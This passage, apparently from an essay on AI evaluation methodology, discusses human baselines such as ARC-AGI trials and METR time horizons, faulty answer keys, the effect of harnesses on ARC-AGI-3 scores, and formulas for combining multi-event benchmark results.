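At the other extreme, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose the world's population as the standard in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. They point out that researchers often compare AI with whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students or collaborators. They would set each question's level at L = −log(p), where p is the share of the world's population that could answer it, and fit the base of the logarithm separately for each ability. With base 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3.

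Since nobody can test a representative sample of humanity on every benchmark, the researchers use language models to estimate the world's results from those of a smaller group. To check the method, they gave the models one subgroup's results, such as those of the younger participants, and had them estimate the results of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests, the estimates were off by only 3 or 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, an international school test in mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points. The TIMSS estimates had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true figures, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted results, so it seems the researchers would have done better to use the unadjusted results. This is discouraging for a method meant to cover the whole world, where differences between countries matter most.

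### Puzzles that somebody can solve

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few grids before and after a hidden rule has changed them, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the puzzles on 407 people with varied occupations. The participants worked alone at computers in a conference room, for $115 to $150 per 90-minute session plus $5 for each puzzle solved. They made 13,405 attempts at test grids, and 62 percent of the attempts succeeded.

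The researchers then used these results to choose the puzzles. A puzzle advanced only if at least two people had solved at least part of it within their first two attempts. Between 2 and 10 people tried each puzzle in the final set, and at least two solved it. A machine is therefore unlikely to fail because a puzzle is broken or impossible.

On the final set, people solved 66 percent of the test grids they attempted, or 75 percent of attempts when the researchers grouped the results by puzzle, so the standard doesn't mean that humans score 100 percent. A machine that solved 85 percent would do better than the average participant but would still fail puzzles that ordinary people had solved. The two-person rule is also quite lenient. If ten people try a puzzle and each has a 30 percent chance of solving it, at least two will succeed about 85 percent of the time.

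The average human score may understate how well more patient people would do, because Chollet and colleagues counted any look at a puzzle longer than five seconds as an attempt. Someone who looked briefly at a hard puzzle and moved on could lower the average.

The human standard for the first version of the test was based on even less evidence. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that two people tried its private puzzles, scoring 97 and 98 percent and together solving all of them. *H-ARC* (2024) later gave each of the public puzzles to about ten random people online. Of these puzzles, 98.8 percent were solved by at least one person, which is again better evidence of what somebody can do than of what most people can do. For the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tested 486 members of the public and compared AI systems' efficiency with that of the median person.

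### Human time as a unit

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task takes people and then asks how long a task an AI can handle. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that gives less weight to very slow attempts. Then AI agents attempted every task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve:

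p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and zero into one half. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the agent succeeds half the time, so h is its 50 percent time horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the agent itself may finish in minutes.

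Time is easy to understand and, unlike an exam score, has no maximum. But someone still has to build the long tasks and time people doing them. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set of tasks, and the best models have already reached that range. In March, METR (2026) put the set at about 230 tasks, and researchers had estimated some of the human times rather than measuring them.

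The choice of people affects time horizons as much as it affects percentiles. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. A repair might take a maintainer one hour and a contractor ten, so an AI that could do it would get a very different horizon depending on whom METR had timed. The AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times better. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new employee or a freelancer, rather than for someone who already knows the project.

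METR also leaves out failed attempts. On the longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, or about half. Suppose three people finish a task in about three hours and three others give up after eight (again, invented numbers). METR would record this as a three-hour task, although half the people couldn't finish it in eight. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) says people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, but concedes that counting the failures would increase its estimates of task length. The same note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

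If people fail half the time on long tasks, it may be unfair to hold a machine to the same fixed success rate at every task length. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing the machine's success rate with the human rate on tasks of the same length. METR has been reluctant to do this because its participants had little incentive to finish the long tasks. Another forum discussion, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, quotes a calculation that Claude Opus 4.5 would fall behind people at only 35.9 minutes if properly motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks. A guess about how hard people would work for more money can therefore change a machine's rating from far above human level to far below it.

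### Human baselines in practice

Most published comparisons are much less careful than DeepMind's plan. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Wei and others that found small samples or convenience samples, different test questions for people and machines, and results reported without a statement of uncertainty.

Several benchmarks from 2026 have similar weaknesses, though their documentation is fairly open about them. For *Think Fast* (2026), which measures how well models do without writing out their reasoning, the researchers recruited people through their own professional networks. They collected 733 attempts but couldn't tell how many people had made them, because their two sets of records had no shared participant identifiers.

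*CogArena* (2026) tests AI agents on psychology experiments and takes its human scores from earlier studies. In one picture-recognition task, the new pictures are probably easier than the original photographs. People would likely score higher on the new version too, so comparing the agents with the old human scores overstates how well they do relative to people.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests AI on building other AI agents for business tasks. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours. They could use Claude Opus 4.8 as an assistant, and their work was compared with agents that Opus 4.8 had built on its own. This follows the rule that people should have the same tools as the machine, but it means the benchmark compares a person using Opus with Opus alone. That comparison is useful for measuring what the person adds, but not what people could do by themselves.

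*TasteVal* (2026) handles this better. It tests judgement in choosing research experiments, and its 24 experts were allowed to have Opus 4.8 write their code but not to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The researchers paid each expert to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human standard. That standard gets harder to beat as more people attempt a task. The better of two randomly chosen experts is, on average, at about the 67th percentile, while the best of ten is at about the 91st. If some events had two testers and others had ten, "expert level" would be a higher standard in the events with ten.

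Most of this would matter less if readers could see it. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, developers should state how many people took part in the human test, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also report the human results, the resources people could use, and any differences from the AI's test. Developers who ran no human test should explain why. The organisers of a multi-event benchmark could adopt these requirements almost unchanged.

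### When people and machines fail differently

Percentiles can mislead even when the sample is perfect. For example, a person and a machine might both answer 30 of 40 questions correctly, which gives them the same percentile. If the person misses the ten hardest questions while the machine misses ten scattered ones, including two that nearly every child could answer, you could rely on only the person for easy work.

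Romero and colleagues reply that people and machines do tend to fail on the same things, provided researchers have a good measure of difficulty. They cite work on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, where success fell as the problems got harder. A METR study by Kwa and colleagues also supports them, since the time a task takes people explained about 80 percent of the variation in how often AI models succeeded at it.

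But that figure averages over all the models, and individual models are less predictable. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes the model's horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks and always failed on another third. Human time is therefore a good guide to how many such tasks GPT-5 will complete, but not to which ones.

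The reply is even weaker for other kinds of task. According to METR's January note, time horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software work, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes, so it would not pass the Wozniak test.

Separate percentiles for each ability would show the gap between the machine's skill at making coffee and at writing code, but not its mistakes on two very easy questions out of the 40. Organisers could find such mistakes by sorting the questions by how many people got them right and reporting the machine's results for each group. Users would probably want to know if the machine can't answer a question that 95 percent of people can.

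## Writing, running and marking the tests

Somebody has to write good questions and know the right answers before anyone can sort the questions by difficulty or give them to a thousand people. This is a lot of work for a benchmark with 20 events. The organisers also have to run every system under conditions they can defend. A bad answer key or a change in the software around a model can move a score by tens of points.

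### Tests written by a program

Adams and colleagues wanted software to do nearly all the work of writing, running and marking the tests. For each I-athlon event, the designers would write a generator, a program that produces as many different tests as anyone needs. A few settings would determine how hard each test is, and a second program would mark the results.

The idea comes from CAPTCHA, the puzzle on websites that asks visitors to type some distorted letters. A CAPTCHA program first picks a random string, such as "KWMTR". It then draws the letters and warps the picture enough that software can't read it but most people still can. Marking is easy because the program starts with the answer and only has to compare it with what the visitor typed.

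Whenever somebody wrote software that could read one kind of CAPTCHA, designers made a harder kind. Adams and colleagues count each defeat as an advance in AI, and they hoped to start the same cycle for other abilities. The task would stay the same at every level, but the generator would vary how much information the test-taker gets or how much noise it contains. In an object-identification event, for example, the generator would overlay pieces of many photographs, and its choice of photographs would determine the correct answers. Some of the advances might be small, though, since a program that reads warped letters may not be able to do anything else.

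The generator makes its choices from a starting number called a seed. The choices look random, but the same seed always produces the same ones. If the organisers record that a machine took a planning test at level four with seed 48213, another team can enter that seed years later and get the same blocks in the same places. They can then check the result, or give their own system the same test and compare the two systems.

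Anyone with the generator and the seed can produce the test in advance, so the organisers should draw the seeds after the teams have handed in their systems and publish the seeds afterwards. To prevent tampering, Adams and colleagues propose running the generators and marking programs on a secure shared server and keeping a permanent archive of every test and result.

### One planning event at two levels

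The planning event in the I-athlon uses virtual blocks, much like physics puzzle games on phones. The generator can vary the number, size, shape and starting position of the blocks, and can add wind or earthquakes. A system has to build a tower of a certain height and earns extra points for using fewer blocks and fewer attempts. Adams and colleagues don't work out the levels, so the following numbers are invented.

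At level one, the generator supplies four flat blocks of equal width, with heights of 2, 3, 4 and 5 units, and the task is to build a tower at least 8 units high. You can solve this by always adding the tallest remaining block. The first two make 9 units, and two is the fewest possible because no single block is tall enough.

At level four, the target is 21 units, and an earthquake knocks down any tower in which a block rests on a narrower one. Two of the six blocks have round tops, so nothing can stand on them.

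| Block | Height | Width | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | round |
| B | 8 | 1 | round |
| C | 7 | 2 | flat |
| D | 6 | 4 | flat |
| E | 5 | 3 | flat |
| F | 4 | 5 | flat |

Taking the tallest blocks no longer works. A and B can't both be in the tower, because each would have to be at the top. A on top of C and D would reach 22 units, but C is narrower than A, so the earthquake would knock the tower down. With E in place of C, the tower is stable but only 20 units high. The only three-block solution leaves out the tallest block. It has D at the bottom, then C, then B, and is exactly 21 units high. A less careful planner could still reach 24 units with the four blocks F, D, E and A.

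The marking program runs the earthquake and checks whether the tower is still standing at the required height. Suppose it gives 60 points for that, up to 20 for avoiding unnecessary blocks (minus 10 for each one) and up to 20 for needing few attempts (minus 5 for each attempt after the first). A machine that loses its first tower by putting A on C, and then builds the four-block tower, gets 60 + 10 + 15 = 85 points.

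To award the points for economy, the program has to find the smallest number of blocks that works. With six blocks it can try every possible tower, because there are only 1,956 ways to stack one or more of them. With 20 blocks there are more than six billion billion, so the designers would need a faster method. The generator could also start from a finished tower and take it apart, much as a CAPTCHA program starts from the letters. This guarantees that a solution exists, but another tower might use fewer blocks.

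The difficulty settings need checking too. Even at level four, the generator will sometimes produce a test that can be solved by always taking the tallest block. The designers could run a simple program that does this and throw away every level-four test it solves. They would still need human results to confirm that people find level four harder than level three.

Blocks are also unusually easy to mark, and Adams and colleagues admit that marking would probably be harder for other abilities. Several of their events ask the system to explain its answers. Another asks for an imagined scenario and gives more points for complex interactions among more characters. A program can count the characters, but then a system could score well by adding twenty people who only say hello. The organisers could ask a language model to judge the stories, but that would make the marking partly subjective again.

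### Secret tests

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge and GoodAI, a research institute in Prague, ran the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest planned for June 2019. They had people write the tests, borrowed the tasks from research on animal minds, and kept the tests secret. Matthew Crosby, one of the researchers, told Digital Trends that doing everything animals can do is seen as a step toward doing everything humans can.

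The plan was for 100 tests in 10 categories. One category was about object permanence, the knowledge that an object still exists after it moves behind another. Others tested whether an AI agent prefers more food to less, or remembers a scene well enough to get through a maze in the dark. The $10,000 prize was for the agent that did well across the categories, so this was a multi-event benchmark that compared AI with animals rather than people.

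Teams could train their agents in a practice environment but wouldn't see the tests before the competition. Crosby expected agents trained by trial and error to do very well on many of the tests. But such agents usually practise in the same environment over and over, and an agent that has only learned where the food is in the practice rooms won't find it in a new one.

Even when a test is kept secret, it can be unclear what it measures. Experts on animal cognition disagree about how much understanding an animal needs to solve some of these puzzles, and Crosby acknowledged the risk of seeing intelligence in behaviour that has a simpler explanation. For example, an agent could pass a test of object permanence by always heading for the place where the food was last visible. Testers could partly rule this out by varying the scene, for instance by moving the hiding place while the agent watches.

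Crosby also hoped the tests would become a permanent testbed for researchers. This is hard to combine with secrecy, because developers can train on the tests once they are public. A generator would help, since it could keep the basic situation (food disappears behind a wall) and produce new walls, distances and distractions for every contest.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, tests whether a language model gets easy questions right every time. Most benchmarks give a system one attempt at each question, or several attempts of which only one has to succeed. The exam's designers include Ryan Burnell, whose plan for measuring ten cognitive faculties also came from DeepMind.

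The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with four versions of the same task. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

To find out what to test, the researchers first collected popular social media posts about silly mistakes by AI models. They then wrote new questions. Each had to test a single skill, be easy to explain, require no expertise, and be simple enough that a leading model's failure would look absurd. At least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI also had to get the question wrong at least once in four attempts.

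Because of this last requirement, the exam isn't a fair sample of easy questions. Someone who asks a model ordinary easy questions will probably see fewer mistakes than the results suggest. The requirement also puts the five models at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers chose questions partly based on those models' mistakes.

The main measure is called family pass^4. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, explains that a model has to get all four versions right across repeated attempts. With four attempts at each version, this means 16 correct answers. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ be the model's chances of getting each version right on one attempt. If the attempts are independent, its chance of passing the family is

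family pass^4 = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)⁴

and its overall result is the average over all families.

Suppose a model always gets three versions of the neon sign question right, and gets the fourth right nine times out of ten. Its average on single attempts is 97.5 percent, but with four attempts at each version, its chance of getting all 16 answers right is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent.

The published scores fit this reading of the measure. Kelly and colleagues report that the five best models got 96 to 98 percent of the questions right on single attempts, but only 80.5 to 92.4 percent on family pass^4, with an average of 85.8 percent. If one attempt at each version were enough, each wrong answer could make only one family fail, and a model with 96 percent on single attempts would score at least about 82 percent. The lowest of the five scores, 80.5 percent, is below that. All five models got 100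 percent on the lenient version of the measure, which requires only one success in four tries. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and the strict measure ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

The strict scores would have been much worse if the models made their mistakes at random. A model that is right 96 percent of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 52 percent of the time, and one that is right 98 percent of the time would do so 72 percent of the time. So the best models must be making most of their mistakes on the same few questions. Most of these questions involve pictures. Visual perception errors account for 73 percent of wrong answers, and the most common are misjudging position or direction and miscounting objects. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

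For users this is better than random error, because they can learn not to trust a model to count the mugs in a photograph. It would also help to know how people do on the same strict measure. Someone who makes a careless mistake on one question in a hundred would get all 16 right about 85 percent of the time, which is close to the average of the five best models.

DeepMind keeps 432 of the 544 questions private and runs the models without internet access. The public has until 15 December to respond to its invitation to submit everyday questions that models still get wrong. The families also offer some protection, since a model that has memorised the answer to one version can still fail the other three.

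### Wrong answer keys

If an answer key is wrong, a marking program will reject the right answer every time. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a much harder benchmark that DeepMind's exam is named after, has this problem. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the research organisation FutureHouse found that about 29 percent of the benchmark's chemistry and biology answers were incorrect or misleading, judging by the published literature. The benchmark's experts spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answers fully.

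Errors like these limit the score that correct answers can earn. If one answer in five in the key is wrong, an expert who answers every question correctly scores only 80 percent. The errors also make systems look more alike. A system that can answer 90 percent of the questions correctly would score about 72 percent, and one that can answer 80 percent would score about 64, so the gap shrinks from ten points to eight. A system whose training data included the faulty key could score higher than both.

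SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, uses small test programs instead of a conventional answer key to check whether each repair works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve, which made up 27.6 percent of the benchmark. At least 59.4 percent of the audited problems, or about 82, had test programs that reject correct repairs. Those problems make up about 16 percent of the whole benchmark, so a flawless programmer could have lost up to 16 points.

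OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The two faults make each other worse, because a model that remembers the original programmer's repair will pass a badly written test that may reject a correct repair another model worked out itself. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

Even mathematics tests can contain many errors, although a good mathematician can check the answers. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a corrected version of its FrontierMath benchmark, which addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure of 97.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra on that tier. Such a high score is also some evidence that the corrected answers are right, because a solver working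 independently would rarely agree with a wrong answer key. This reasoning fails if the solver had seen the key, because it would then match the wrong answers too.

The physics benchmark TheoPhysEval had errors even though its makers put a lot of work into each question. According to *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026), an article on the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk, the Indian physicist Suvrat Raju started it after he gave an AI model a problem he had solved but never published. The model got it wrong but did better than he expected. He and a colleague then asked other physicists for small unpublished results, each of which would take a leading researcher about a day to work out. Contributors had to either give up publishing their result elsewhere or do a small study just for the benchmark. In all, 35 researchers produced 50 questions.

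The team at first gave GPT-6 Astra a score of nearly 90 percent. To find its errors, they asked it to compare its answers with the human ones, and it pointed out subtle mistakes in the human answers. After checking, the team raised its score to 49 out of 50. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, said he had written one of the faulty answers. The question set was small, and the specialists who wrote it were writing about their own results. Roughly one in ten of their answers seems to have been wrong.

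The TheoPhysEval team and OpenAI both looked for errors where models had apparently failed. This is a sensible start, but it mostly finds errors that make scores too low. If a model makes the same mistake as the answer key's writer, it gets the point and nobody rechecks the answer. Software tests that are too lenient also go unnoticed, because faulty fixes pass them. Auditing only failures will therefore tend to raise scores. The organisers of a multi-event benchmark should also check a random sample of the answers that the marking program accepted.

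### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the harness

Even with a perfect answer key, a model's score depends on the harness, the software around the model. The best-known dispute about this is over ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the ARC puzzles.

The first two versions of ARC-AGI used still grids, but ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. Players must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. One of the games is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, lists four abilities the games are meant to test: exploring, building a model of how the game works, finding the goal, and planning how to reach it. ARC Prize says people can solve every game.

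The score depends on whether a system finishes a level and how many actions it needs. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, excluding those who gave up. If the baseline is 40, a system that needs 120 actions counts as less efficient than a typical successful player, and it has probably spent a lot of time pressing buttons at random.

Leading models scored close to zero on these games when ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026. NBot's *What are the top scores on ARC-AGI-3 benchmark?* (2026), an automated news summary, gives the top score at launch as 0.37 percent, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 reached 7.78 percent on 9 July and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent on 24 July.

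Five days later OpenAI objected to the way ARC Prize had tested its model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports OpenAI's results from running GPT-5.6 Sol with its own software and two settings enabled. One setting carried the model's reasoning over from one move to the next. The other, called compaction, summarised older parts of a long session so that the model could keep using them. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

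The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. This is like playing a long board game and forgetting all your thoughts after every move. You might still play well if you could write yourself good notes, but you would spend much of your time working out the same things again.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did before each answer.

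| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures of 62.7 and 99.9 percent come from different levels of effort. At the same level, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter added between 36 and 80 points. The amount of reasoning Astra did hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter but mattered a great deal with the Standard harness, where, oddly, a little reasoning was worse than none. Perhaps Astra relied on thoughts it was about to lose and so wrote poorer notes, but this is only a guess.

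The runs with the Provider Adapter scored better and cost less. At maximum effort, the run cost about $17,000 with the Provider Adapter, compared with $26,000 with the Standard harness. On the games that Astra solved with both, it used about half as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) with the Provider Adapter.

### Which harness is fair?

Constantin (2026) takes the critical view in her headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. There is a good case for this view. The 99.9 percent score depends on features OpenAI built for its own model, and nobody outside the company can see the reasoning the model carries forward. ARC Prize wants the same minimal interface for every company, so that differences in scores come from the models. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that interface, deciding for itself what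 to write down.

OpenAI replies that benchmarks always measure a model together with the technical setup around it. Even a common interface can favor some models over others. If one company has trained its model to build on earlier reasoning and another hasn't, an interface that discards that reasoning hurts the first model more. The Decoder reports that the July dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface for OpenAI's model that lacked features Claude's interface already had.

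Constantin's headline seems too strong. The Provider Adapter doesn't contain the rules of any game or a strategy for winning it, so Astra still had to work those out. Similar settings had helped GPT-5.6 Sol a lot in July but left it far below 99.9 percent. Astra's 62.7 percent was itself a record. It would be more accurate to say that Astra could solve nearly all the games but lost track of what it was doing in many of them when the harness discarded its reasoning.

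Which harness is fair depends on the comparison. The Standard harness has the advantage of giving models from different companies the same setup. The Provider Adapter seems closer to fair for comparing a machine with people, since the human players could also remember their thoughts between moves. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines.

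A third harness let Astra write and run its own programs, and Astra wrote a different set of tools for each game. For the maze with the guards, it wrote one program to find a route, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. The human players could not run code and did not even have a scratch pad, so their results are not comparable with Astra's from this harness. ARC Prize therefore says that Astra's results here describe the model and its tools together.

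ARC Prize now plans to publish labeled results for both of its main harnesses. A result on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* may come from either one, but ARC Prize's general results table lists a single figure for each model, without the harness. GPT-6's 99.95 percent in that table fits only the Provider Adapter, while Claude Opus 5's 30.16 percent dates from July, when the official tests didn't allow features like the adapter's. The table therefore exaggerates how much the models improved that summer.

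Later results in the same table include several scores near 100 percent. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.46 percent in October. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09 percent and GPT-6.2 100 percent. Several other models from the same two months scored below 6 percent, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 5.81 percent and Meta's Muse Spark Open with 0.42 percent. Readers can't tell how much of that gap comes from the models unless the harness is named next to each figure.

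## Combining the results into one measure

A benchmark with 20 events gives each system 20 scores, but most readers will want to know which system did best overall. Adams and colleagues planned a standard formula for the I-athlon's total score but didn't supply one. They noted that some events are better signs of intelligence than others, and that people might find it hard to agree on how much each event should count.

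Adams and colleagues wanted to encourage broadly intelligent systems, so they needed a better formula than the obvious one of adding up the levels. The I-athlon has 21 candidate events with five levels each. Under simple addition, a system that reached level three in every event would get 63 points, while a system that reached level five in 13 events but couldn't reach level one in the other eight would get 65.

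### Decathlon points

World Athletics, the sport's governing body, turns a decathlete's running times into points with this formula:

points = A(B − T)^C

T is the time in seconds, and B is the time at which a runner gets nothing. C determines whether an improvement is worth more to a fast runner than to a slow one, and A scales the result so that the ten events are worth roughly the same. For the 100 metres, A is 25.4347, B is 18 and C is 1.81. A runner who finishes in 11 seconds therefore gets

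25.4347 × (18 − 11)^1.81 = 861 points

after rounding down. A time of 11.5 seconds is worth 753 points and 10.5 seconds is worth 975, so the half second from 11 to 10.5 earns slightly more than the half second before it. Going from 14.5 to 14 seconds earns only 67 points. This happens because C is greater than 1.

People choose these constants, and Adams and colleagues point out that the decathlon's scoring has changed over the years as athletes improved. One change, in 1985, decided who held the world record. Under the old tables, Daley Thompson's result from the 1984 Olympics was level with Jürgen Hingsen's best. The new tables gave Thompson 8,847 points and Hingsen 8,832 for the same performances.

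Rebuffi, Bilen and Vedaldi (2017) brought this kind of scoring to machine learning in *Learning multiple visual domains with residual adapters*. In their Visual Domain Decathlon, a system has to recognise pictures in ten different collections, including flowers, traffic signs and handwritten characters. For each collection,

points = 1000 × ((M − E) / M)²

where E is the system's error rate and M is twice the error rate of a reference network trained for that collection. A system with an error rate above M gets zero. Matching the reference network earns 250 points, and a perfect result earns 1,000.

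This accounts for some events being harder than others. An error rate of 10 percent might be excellent for one collection and poor for another, but 250 points always means "as good as the reference". An I-athlon could use a human baseline as its reference.

The square is less suitable for measuring general ability because it rewards uneven performance. Suppose the reference network has an error rate of 20 percent in two collections. A system that matches it in both gets 500 points, while one that is perfect in the first and wrong 40 percent of the time in the second gets 1,000. The decathlon formula for the 100 metres also rewards unevenness. This does little harm in athletics, because nobody reaches the top level with an excellent sprint and a very poor javelin throw, but AI systems can be that uneven.

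### Three kinds of average

Suppose system A scores 95 out of 100 on eight events and 5 on the other two, while system B scores 75 on all ten.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 77 | 75 |
| Geometric mean | 53 | 75 |
| Minimum | 5 | 75 |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, the sum of the scores divided by their number. For the geometric mean, you multiply the n scores together and take the nth root:

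geometric mean of A = (95⁸ × 5²)^(1/10) ≈ 53

The minimum is simply the worst score.

Which improvements would raise system A's overall score most depends on how the results are combined. Raising its eight good scores from 95 to 100 would increase the arithmetic mean from 77 to 81, while raising its two bad scores from 5 to 10 would increase it only to 78. The geometric mean would rise more from improving the bad scores, from 53 to 61, compared with 55 for perfecting the good ones. The minimum would rise only if both bad scores improved.

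The best average depends on whether strengths can make up for weaknesses in the work people want done. If jobs draw on the ten abilities at random, and A fails any job that needs either of its two weak ones, then A can do 80 percent of jobs that need one ability, 47 percent of those that need three, and 22 percent of those that need five. So the arithmetic mean is a fair guide to simple jobs but much too high for complicated ones.

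Using the minimum score discards nearly all the results and is sensitive to bad luck. If B's true ability is 75 in every event and each measured score is typically off by about three points, the worst of its ten scores will be about 70 on average. A faulty answer key in one event could also decide the competition.

### The scores in "A Definition of AGI"

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean. Each of their ten domains is worth 10 points, and the total is the AGI score.

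| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain over GPT-4 came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. Both models earned their 3 points for speed by reading, writing and calculating quickly, and scored zero on the other seven speed tests.

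Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to emphasise breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5 would score 66 percent if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted double, but 50 percent if the three memory domains counted double instead. How abilities are divided into domains also affects their weight. If long-term memory were one domain out of nine, rather than two out of ten, GPT-5 would score 61 percent.

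Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100 percent describes a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, rather than someone with a college degree. This is a higher standard than the phrase "well-educated adult" might suggest.

There don't seem to be any published scores for 2026 models. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the original table in November. The 57 percent figure is therefore a year out of date as a measure of current AI. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, one of the researchers behind the definition, forecast a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030.

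His threshold at least excludes any system that scores zero in one domain, because such a system can't score more than 90 percent overall. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90 percent but has no long-term memory storage. They write that it would have a kind of amnesia and that its high total could mislead people.

The choice of average doesn't affect whether a system scores 100. Each score is capped at 100, so the arithmetic mean can be 100 only if every score is 100, and then the geometric mean and minimum are 100 too. This fits the reading of the definition in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), under which an AGI has to match the well-educated adult across the whole profile and neither model passes. The formula still matters for judging how far a system has progressed, which is what most people use the score for.

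### Penalising uneven ability

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the arithmetic mean lets brilliance in one domain pay for complete failure in another. He replaces it with the generalised mean, a formula that contains all the averages above:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The scores are s₁ to sₙ, and p controls how far a good score can make up for a bad one. With p = 1, the combined measure is the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores more than the geometric mean does and would give system A only 21. As p approaches −∞, the measure approaches the lowest score.

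Fourati calculates the mean for every p from −1 to 1, plots the results as a curve, and takes the curve's average height. A system with the same score in every domain has a flat curve, so its overall score stays the same. GPT-4's score drops from 27 percent to 7 percent, and GPT-5's drops from 58 percent to 24 percent. The 58 percent is one point higher than the figure Hendrycks and colleagues give.

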